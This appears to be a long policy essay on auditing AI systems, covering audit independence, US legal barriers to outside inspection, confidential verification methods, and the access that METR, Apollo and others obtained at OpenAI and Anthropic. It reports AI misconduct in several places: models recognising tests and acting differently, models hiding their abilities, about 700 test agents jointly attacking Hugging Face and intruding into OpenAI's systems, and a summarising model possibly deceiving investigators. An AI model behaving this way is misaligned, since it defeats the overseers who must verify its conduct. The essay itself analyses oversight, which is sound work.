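The Volkswagen case is the closest match, because both a provider and a language model can behave differently when they recognise a test. The best equivalent of a road test is to query an AI system through ordinary customer accounts, with realistic tasks and no warning. This is harder to keep secret than a drive in a rented car, because the provider can usually see every query. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-detecting software deliberately, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, in which case investigators would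 find no incriminating emails.

Gujarat's method would work best where an auditor produces a number that someone else can check. New York City could pick a fifth of its bias audits at random and have a second auditor recalculate the impact ratios from the original applicant records. This would probably have exposed the audit that used a random-number generator. It would also discourage employers and vendors from supplying a spreadsheet with only selected records, if the second auditor could get the full records directly from the tool.

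Assigning auditors by lottery would be harder with frontier developers. Gujarat had hundreds of broadly similar plants and dozens of certified audit firms, while there are only a few frontier developers and few people who can test their models for the gravest risks. An auditor picked by lottery might not understand the model or might have weak security. A regulator could reduce both problems by drawing only from firms it had already vetted, but if there were few of them, the choice of auditor would be less random.

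AI systems also change between audits. A company's 2025 accounts stay the same while the auditor reads them in 2026, but a developer can alter its model or safeguards the day after the auditor leaves. In one respect, though, AI should be easier to check than chimney smoke, which disperses. A developer can keep an exact copy of the model it tested and the settings it used, so a second team could repeat the test months later. A law would have to require the developer to keep the copy and let the team use it, which the Illinois act does not expressly do.

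To account for changes made after the test, an auditor might examine how the developer decides whether an update needs new testing. Financial auditors do something similar when they test a company's internal controls as well as its figures. But Facebook's assessments also consisted of checking procedures. To avoid the same result, the auditor would have to be free to add procedures that management left out and to test some of the updated models herself.

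The accounting system's best feature is that a company cannot do without its auditor's approval, but this is difficult to copy for AI while standards are unsettled. An accountant who refuses approval can cite a detailed rule, such as one on when a company must report a partnership's debts as its own. An AI auditor who blocked a model's release because she found its biological weapons tests too easy would often have no such rule to cite, and would have to rely heavily on her own judgement.

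Short and colleagues found that supply-chain auditors with more training and experience reported more violations, as did auditors who had not been to the site before. These two qualities can conflict in a field with few experienced auditors, because a company that must change auditors often may end up with ones who know very little. Changing some members of the audit team each year would lose less knowledge than replacing the whole firm.

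### The argument that the comparison misleads

Famous failures are a biased sample of audits, because an audit that gets a locked exit opened rarely makes the news. The disasters show that companies can pass audits while hiding or overlooking serious dangers, but we can't tell from them how many dangers the same audits removed. Of these five cases, only the one in Gujarat compared similar companies under two audit systems, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors.

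A deeper objection is that auditors in older industries mostly knew what to look for, such as a reading above the legal limit or a locked exit. They often failed because they had a reason not to look or not to report what they saw. AI auditors may fail because nobody yet knows how to find the problem. In the experiment on models that hid their abilities, the auditors had no client to please and still got most of the models wrong at first. If ignorance is the main obstacle, paying auditors from a central pool will make them more independent, but they will still mostly be guessing. Random assignment could make audits worse by stopping a conscientious developer from hiring the best auditors.

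This objection is strong when an auditor has to judge whether a frontier model is safe, but much weaker when she has to check whether the developer ran the test it promised, on the version it released, and reported the result accurately. She can check that from records, and the main risks are the familiar ones that she doesn't get the records or has a reason to be lenient.

Vague standards also give an auditor more room to be lenient. In Gujarat, an auditor had to invent a number to please the plant, and anyone with the right instruments could prove it false. EY did not have to invent anything to accept Meta's own definition of "frequently". An AI auditor who wants to be hired again could likewise accept the developer's view of what counts as a sufficient test, and without an agreed standard nobody could prove her wrong. So it matters more who selects and pays the auditor while the knowledge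 is missing, although better incentives can't replace that knowledge.

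## Which legal barriers keep outsiders out, and when do courts remove them?

The law can keep out even a competent, independent auditor. A company can claim that the records she wants are trade secrets, that a duty to publish them violates its freedom of speech, or that she broke its terms of service. In the United States, trade-secret and free-speech claims are stronger against a law that requires a company to publish information than against one that requires it to show the information to an examiner in confidence.

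### What a trade secret claim protects

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The bank's scoring formula would probably qualify. American federal law lets anyone work out a secret by reverse engineering, so a consultant who discovers from 1,000 test applications that the model penalises a postcode has not stolen a trade secret. The contract for her test account may still forbid reverse engineering.

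The leading case on whether a government can publish such secrets is Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research on the safety of its pesticides to get permission to sell them, and a 1978 law then let the agency publish that research. The court ruled that trade secrets are property and that publishing one can be a "taking", for which the Constitution requires compensation. Whether publication was a taking depended on what the government had promised when the company submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed secrecy for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so publishing such data from those years would be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted later, when it knew the agency might publish them.

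Confidential inspection mostly avoids this problem, because a secret keeps its value if the auditor doesn't share it with competitors. If a state requires publication, it can reduce the risk of owing compensation by announcing its terms before companies do the work. California did not quite do this with AB 2013, its law on training-data summaries, because Governor Newsom signed it in September 2024 but it covers models released since January 2022.

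In return for its data, Monsanto also received permission to sell a dangerous product. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the right to sell raisins as a comparable benefit. A developer that needs no licence to sell a chatbot could argue that it is more like a raisin grower than a pesticide maker. A licensing law such as the proposed MONITOR Act would weaken that argument.

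Even when a state wins in court, it may publish very little. Oregon makes drug companies explain large price increases to a state agency, which posts the reports online but may publish a trade secret only if the public interest requires it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the law in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). By May 2020, companies had claimed 4,865 trade secrets in 1,112 reports. By the end of 2023, the total had passed 10,500, and Oregon had not published any of them. SB 53's right to redact could have the same effect, since California has no inspector who routinely checks whether redactions cover real secrets.

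An exception in trade secret law could help the Illinois auditor whose confidentiality agreement discourages her from contacting the state. Since 2016, federal law has shielded individuals from trade secret claims if they reveal a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But the exception does not clearly defeat a claim for breach of contract, and the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year.

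### Ways to inspect without publishing

There are several ways to give an examiner access while protecting the company's secrets.

| Method | What the examiner can verify | What she cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| On-site review | Anything in the records the company shows her, if she has enough time | Whether the company left records out |
| Protective order, in which a judge limits who may see the evidence | The same, often with copies that her experts can test in their own office | Matters the judge considers irrelevant to the lawsuit |
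| Secure computing environment | The results of programs she runs on the full data or model | Whether the company loaded the real data, and any details the environment hides |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That a particular model gave particular answers | Whether the data are genuine, or whether customers get the same model |

Parties to copyright suits against OpenAI have tried some of these methods. Lawyers for a group of authors could read the company's training data only at its San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection. The New York Times searched the data on two virtual machines (simulated computers) that OpenAI controlled, which gave OpenAI control over the newspaper's saved work too. In November 2024, after the newspaper's team had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased its work on one of the machines. They recovered much of it, but without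 the original file names and folders. The Times had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the newspaper had requested.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, apply it to a lender with a secret credit model. For the bank, it would work roughly like this:

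1. The bank gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of its model. Any change to the model would change the fingerprint.
2. They agree on a set of applications and fingerprint those too.
3. The bank runs the model and produces a proof that the fingerprinted model gave these answers to these applications.
4. The auditor checks the proof, which tells her nothing about the weights.

The researchers needed about 0.74 seconds to prove one decision by a 7,800-parameter network built for German credit data, and 0.15 seconds to check the proof. At that speed, the bank in the earlier example could prove all 3,200 decisions in about 40 minutes. But each proof took roughly 100,000 times as long as running the model, so using the method on a large language model would take a very large amount of computation.

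Secure hardware is much faster. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite tests in which running a model inside a protected area of a chip took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as normal. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could expose the secrets or let someone falsify the result. Another option is to split the computation among several parties so that none sees everything. This method fails if the parties collude, and in one cited test it took 30 seconds and gigabytes of traffic to classify one image.

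The proof also applies only to the model the bank fingerprinted. The bank could prove that a fair model is fair and then use a different one on its customers, much as Volkswagen did with its pollution controls. To prevent this, Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest having secure hardware confirm which model is running, or linking every real decision to the fingerprint. The auditor also has to decide in advance what she wants proved, so the method works much better for a known question, such as how large the gap between two districts is, than for finding hidden behaviour.

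### When a duty to publish violates free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts judge disclosure laws by one of three tests:

- **Strict scrutiny** requires a compelling public interest and the least restrictive way of serving it. Few laws survive this.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to much commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without going further than necessary.
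- **The Zauderer test** applies to "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a product or service. The duty need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

The most lenient test is named after Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer. He advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure. Most disputes since then have been about which required disclosures count as factual and uncontroversial.

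In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made social media companies report whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court said that a company's existing rules might be commercial speech, but that explaining them in the state's categories would reveal the company's opinions on divisive subjects. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that X would probably win. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

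In August 2026, Judge John Cronan in Manhattan reached the opposite result on a similar New York law. He found that the required reports contained purely factual and uncontroversial information and helped people choose which social media to use (Stempel, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X*). New York is under a different appeals court from California, so a disclosure law that fails in one state may survive in the other.

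AI disclosure laws require some information that is plainly factual and some that is closer to opinion. The number of documents in a dataset and a model's score on a test of biological knowledge are facts. A developer's explanation of why it considers a 1% risk of catastrophe acceptable looks more like the opinions at issue in X Corp. A law that requires test results is therefore easier to defend than one that requires a justification, though readers of the disclosures may want both.

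### xAI's two lawsuits

In December 2025, xAI sued California over AB 2013, the state's AI training data law, claiming that it takes the company's trade secrets, compels its speech and is too vague. The next day, xAI posted a short summary of its training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) gives the fullest account of the decision.

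Bernal thought a dataset could be a trade secret, but xAI had argued mostly in generalities and had not claimed that its own datasets were unique or that its way of cleaning them was unusual. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, because they help people compare products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its free speech claim, but it needed to show that it was likely to win to have the law suspended.

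xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had not ruled by 28 November and that the duty to publish remained in force. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law for now, so even a victory for California would not finally settle whether the law is constitutional.

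Supporters of AB 2013 want the court to use the Zauderer test. In a brief, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and other groups compare the summaries to ingredient lists on food, and point out that xAI's own lawyer compared training data to ingredients when arguing about trade secrets. The comparison fits broad categories of data well but detailed sources less well. Food companies list ingredients without revealing their recipes or suppliers, whereas xAI argues that even a partial list of its sources would show rivals what data to collect.

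xAI's April 2026 suit against Colorado goes further. It challenges the state's AI act, which required companies to guard against discrimination in decisions such as those on jobs and loans. xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that Colorado was forcing it to change what it expressed, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, which Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* describes as the Trump administration's first court action to limit state AI regulation. If courts accepted xAI's argument in full, a state that ordered a company to fix a biased model would also have to meet the strictest constitutional test.

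No court has had to decide that. The parties agreed to pause enforcement, and in May Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law on transparency and consumer rights. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says the change may leave xAI with little or nothing to sue over. HR Dive reports that the court's pause gave xAI 28 days after any replacement to revise its complaint or ask for an injunction. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the suit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

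### Whether a duty to admit an auditor is safer

A duty to admit an auditor is probably less vulnerable to free speech claims than a duty to publish. According to *What you don't know can hurt you*, a Part of the Appeal blog post on the Oregon drug case, a duty to report to the government now faces strict scrutiny in the western states only if it requires a political or ideological statement. Judge Bernal treated AB 2013 less favourably because it makes companies address the public directly, and he would have applied strict scrutiny if the summaries it requires had not been commercial speech. Letting an auditor read existing records requires even less speech than a report, because the company does not have to write anything new.

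The Oregon ruling could still change. The drug companies' trade group, PhRMA (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review it, and xAI filed a brief in the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day*.

The free speech problem returns when a law makes a company publish the auditor's verdict. Under a 2012 federal rule, companies whose products might contain minerals that finance war in central Africa had to investigate, report and in some cases pay for an independent audit. A federal appeals court struck down only the requirement to state that a product had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", which it saw as forcing companies to condemn themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission then stopped asking for the audit unless a company chose to call its products conflict-free, so most companies avoided the audit too. A law that requires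 AI audits should therefore state that the audit requirement stands even if a court strikes down the duty to publish.

Compulsory entry also raises constitutional problems. In City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest records on demand, because owners had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), it held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The court said ordinary health and safety inspections were different. A developer could still cite the case against California's proposed ASSURE Act, under which state-assigned evaluators would work inside companies for much longer than the organisers were allowed on farms. The state would have a good reply, since the evaluators would be there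 to check safety. Illinois faces less of this risk because its developers choose their own auditors and admit them by contract.

### Computer-misuse law and terms of service

Many outsiders, like the engineers who tested Volkswagen's cars, want to test a product without asking its maker. For years they had to worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking law that makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to "exceed authorised access". Prosecutors had argued that this could include breaking a website's terms of service.

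Christian Sandvig and other academics wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers, which the websites' terms prohibited. They sued the government in 2016 to establish that this would not be a crime. In Sandvig v. Barr (2020), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., agreed that breaking a public website's terms does not by itself violate the hacking law.

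The Supreme Court narrowed the law nationwide the next year, in Van Buren v. United States. A Georgia police officer had searched a licence-plate database for money. He was entitled to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court held that misusing information he could lawfully reach was not hacking. Its test is whether the "gates" to the part of the computer someone enters are up (open) or down (closed). The court left open whether a written rule can close a gate or only a technical barrier can. A researcher who tests a chatbot through an ordinary account is therefore fairly safe, but one who gets around a block on her account is taking a greater risk.

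These rulings do not stop a company from suing for breach of contract or closing an account. In August 2021, without a judge's approval, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers behind New York University's Ad Observatory, who also lost access to its official research tools. Thousands of volunteers had installed the project's browser extension, which copied the political ads Facebook showed them and the reasons it gave for showing them. Facebook said it had to protect privacy under its order from the Federal Trade Commission. Sam Levine, then at the commission, replied that the order did not prevent research in the public interest. Facebook conceded that the order had not forced it to act, but it did not restore the accounts.

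Some contract claims fail. X sued two nonprofits that had copied posts to study hate speech, and Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that appeal judges seemed sceptical about reviving the case. But even a weak lawsuit can cost a small research group more than its annual budget.

### Safe harbours for testing

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make a legal promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow set rules on reporting what they find, and a technical promise not to suspend those people's accounts. The technical promise matters because a tester who checks whether a chatbot gives instructions for a weapon looks the same to the developer as someone who wants the weapon. To tell them apart, the developer could let universities or other independent bodies vouch for researchers, or offer an impartial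 appeal after a suspension.

The proposal responded to actual bans. Reid Southen, a film artist, tested the image generator Midjourney and found that it reproduced frames from well-known films. The company banned him more than once.

Longpre and another large group of researchers expanded the proposal in 2025. They argued that a flaw in one model often affects others, so testers should file standard reports that a central body could pass to every affected developer. They also wanted reporting programmes to cover more than security holes. Software companies have long promised not to sue people who report such holes, and several AI companies do the same. But these promises often don't cover reports of a model's biased or dangerous answers, which most AI auditors study. The US Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith research also covers only security research.

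Companies and lawmakers have only partly adopted safe harbours. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard promise covering good-faith AI research that companies can choose to adopt. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to an official safe harbour. Its signatories agree not to take legal action against outside evaluators they have given free access for their testing, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as users' data. Researchers they turn away get no protection. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no safe harbour.

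### What claimants have won in court

A lawsuit can give outsiders access to records that no disclosure law covers, because a judge can order a company to hand over evidence and punish it for refusing. But outsiders must first have a legal claim, and they usually receive only the evidence that claim requires.

Teachers in Houston stopped their school district from dismissing them over secret scores, but they did not get the formula. The district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. Neither the teachers nor the district could check the calculations. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' main claim go to trial because the Constitution requires fair procedures when a government takes away someone's job. He added that if a secret formula made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy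 was to drop the policy and leave the trade secret intact. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify. This constitutional argument works only against public bodies, so it would not help someone refused a loan by a private bank.

In State v. Pickett (2021), a New Jersey appeals court gave Corey Pickett, a murder defendant, proper access to the source code of TrueAllele under a protective order. The prosecution had relied on the program, which estimates how likely it is that a mixed DNA sample contains a particular person's DNA. Its maker had offered to let Pickett's expert read the code under supervision and take handwritten notes, if the expert accepted liability of $1 million for any leak. The program has about 170,000 lines, and by one estimate in the case, reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The court reasoned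 that a judge could not decide whether the program was reliable if the defence had no real chance to test it. The expert could examine the code for the case but not publish it.

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that people in her position can demand an explanation, in terms they can understand, of how the system actually used their data. A company cannot simply hand over a complex formula, but it may be enough to explain how different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

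This would help the bank's rejected applicant a lot. She could learn, for example, that another €200 of monthly income would have got her the loan, and the bank could not refuse just by calling its model secret. But she would not learn how the bank treats other people. Applicants could pool their explanations, as Germany's OpenSCHUFA project did by asking the public to donate their credit reports. Volunteers are not a random sample, though, so a pattern among them may not hold for all the bank's customers.

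**The New York Times** obtained the largest set of records. The newspaper and other publishers asked for users' conversations to find out how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. The full sample is much better evidence because the publishers can use it to estimate how common copying is. If ChatGPT copied an article in one in 100,000 conversations, the sample should contain about 200 examples.

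Auditors could use the same logs to answer many safety questions, such as how often the chatbot encourages suicide when a user mentions it. But the publishers' lawyers may not use them for that, because the court allowed access only for the copyright case and under strict confidentiality.

Court-ordered disclosure can also be incomplete. In another copyright suit, Meta told magazine publishers it had used only nine issues from a 17-year period to train its AI. According to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*, the judge said such a low number "seems rather fanciful to me". Unlike someone reading a summary published under AB 2013, who can only complain, a judge who doubts a disclosure can order the company to search again.

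Claimants' findings rarely reach the public. Protective orders forbid claimants to share them, and many cases settle before a trial makes the evidence public. Claimants also have reason to accept secrecy, since they want money, a job or an acquittal more than a published audit. Usually, someone outside the case has to ask for disclosure. In 2016 a federal judge in New York let a defence expert examine the source code of the city's own DNA software, and the expert found that it dropped some data from its calculations without telling users. A protective order kept the code secret until 2017, when the judge lifted the order at ProPublica's request and ProPublica posted the code online.

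## What access have AI companies given outside evaluators by agreement?

Outsiders have had their deepest access to frontier developers through voluntary agreements, which a company can shape beforehand and doesn't have to repeat. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI let three outside researchers read about 1,300 records of its models' misconduct. In the copyright cases, by contrast, it handed over its users' conversations only after a judge ordered it to.

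METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, has several of these agreements, which have given it more access over time. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from AI agents that work inside those companies. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a survey with a weak sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards.

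### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks worked together and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It is unclear whether the attack met SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. On 29 July, 16 days after the last serious activity against Hugging Face, OpenAI agreed to admit two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

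The agreement listed seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they did. Six resembled questions that METR had published the day before as a guide to investigating such incidents. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. This was a fair question, though the answer could shift some of the blame away from the model.

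OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded similar behaviour during training since May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, or whether OpenAI's repairs were adequate. A regulator deciding whether the company could safely continue would want answers to most of those questions.

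Within these limits, the investigators checked whether OpenAI had given them all the relevant records, which few auditors of AI systems have done. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and first supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. The investigators asked for more and got about 200 others. They also had the agents' messages to one another, so they could pick a message and look for its author's transcript. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

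The investigators could not force OpenAI to fill the gap, but they were free to report it, and they described it in their draft. OpenAI invited them back and supplied a second set of nearly 1,200 transcripts, which overlapped with the first. They then traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author. Without the messages as a second source, they would have had to trust OpenAI's selection, much as New York's auditors have to trust an employer's spreadsheet.

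The evaluators spent a total of six days on site over three visits and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not test how it would behave in other circumstances. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

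METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the team had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack. Sol's summaries often adopted the attackers' point of view, and the investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. METR therefore depended on OpenAI for both the evidence and the model that read it. Using another company's model might have reduced this problem, but OpenAI would probably have had to send its confidential transcripts to a competitor.

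OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the broad scope and terms of the work. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. The investigators said that, apart from redactions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is useful because readers normally can't tell whether redacted text matters. OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. On the same day, OpenAI published its own account, which the investigators had not seen in advance and did not vouch for.

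METR called the exercise an excellent precedent and praised OpenAI's staff for being forthcoming during a busy period. But the investigators admitted in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls on drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their conclusions, though readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. No fee was involved, but the pressure is similar to that on an accountant who hopes to keep a client.

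### The pledges to embed evaluators

The Hugging Face investigators had temporary access, but in September 2026 company leaders promised outsiders a continuing presence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of embedded evaluators (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The team would verify that Anthropic followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Amodei compared this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise on 12 September.

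Within days, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on what such promises should mean. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

1. **Independence.** The company does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and does not make payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
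2. **Variety.** Several organisations cover different risks, and they can report where they disagree with each other or with the company.
3. **Openness.** Evaluators can publish their findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect things like intellectual property, privacy and security.
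4. **Protection.** The company may not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and the evaluator's funding survives them.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments see, and can talk to staff candidly and alone.

The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, along with staff of METR, SecureBio and Transluce, which have all since become evaluators at one of the two companies. These organisations would benefit from better terms, but they also know from experience where the terms fall short.

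### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it lets evaluators read this material and report their conclusions publicly. Six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can make redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

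The first major results showed how much difference redaction makes. To study whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company from August, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)).

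METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted from the public version a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is plausible, and protecting intellectual property is one of the grounds the Forum's letter allows. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it made the decision alone. METR could publish a table of the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, which shows readers roughly what they are taking on trust.

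METR's access still let it see that Anthropic's private risk report was less certain than the public version. The public version, published in August, said that AI had not yet sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just under two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. One indicator in the private report was 1.97, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The Illinois auditors should also be able to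 compare a company's public and private reports.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also dropped one of METR's planned checks before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have examined how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but an outsider cannot tell. California's proposed SB 27 would require verified figures of this kind.

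Gyges argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because it was not independent, had too few staff, and had only authority that Anthropic could revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. In November, METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict therefore reviewed the person's work.

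METR has published criticisms of Anthropic, which is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. It also depends less on any company's money than an ordinary audit firm does, because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Staffing remains a problem, since the eleven weeks of work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. More money or staff would not resolve Gyges's point about authority.

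### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, they can see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with two outside evaluators, Apollo and METR. Six people from Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, will work at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for secretly working against the company, and that the company's monitors would detect a model that reasoned about doing so. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which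 trains a model by rewarding success. OpenAI chose the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it.

The redaction rules for Apollo's work with OpenAI are narrower than those for METR's work with Anthropic. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The effect of these rules will depend largely on what OpenAI calls confidential, since results that embarrass a company often contain technical detail that could be called confidential.

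The rule on what staff say is stricter. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it can verify it in the logs. If nobody kept logs, Apollo needs OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can say only that it declined and explain how this limits the findings. The rule is defensible because people misremember and an evaluator should not publish gossip as fact. But interviews are most valuable for learning what nobody wrote down, and publishing that information depends on the company's confirmation. Staff may also speak less openly if they know a manager will have to approve what they said.

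Goodfire's role is less like an audit. Its specialists in reading models' internals will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. If Goodfire works mainly as a contractor, it would have trouble meeting the Forum's first condition, which rules out other significant business with the company being evaluated.

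Applying the five questions from the start to the three best-documented arrangements gives this picture:

| | Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Three researchers, six days | A METR team, eleven weeks for its first study | Six people, four months |
| What they can see | Transcripts, messages and staff, but not the main model | Internal data, staff and the private risk report | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff |
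| Who chooses the examiner and questions | OpenAI invited them and agreed seven questions | Anthropic invited METR and dropped one planned check | OpenAI chose Apollo, which will assess four listed claims |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just for being unfavourable |
| What follows from a bad finding | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic | Nothing automatic |

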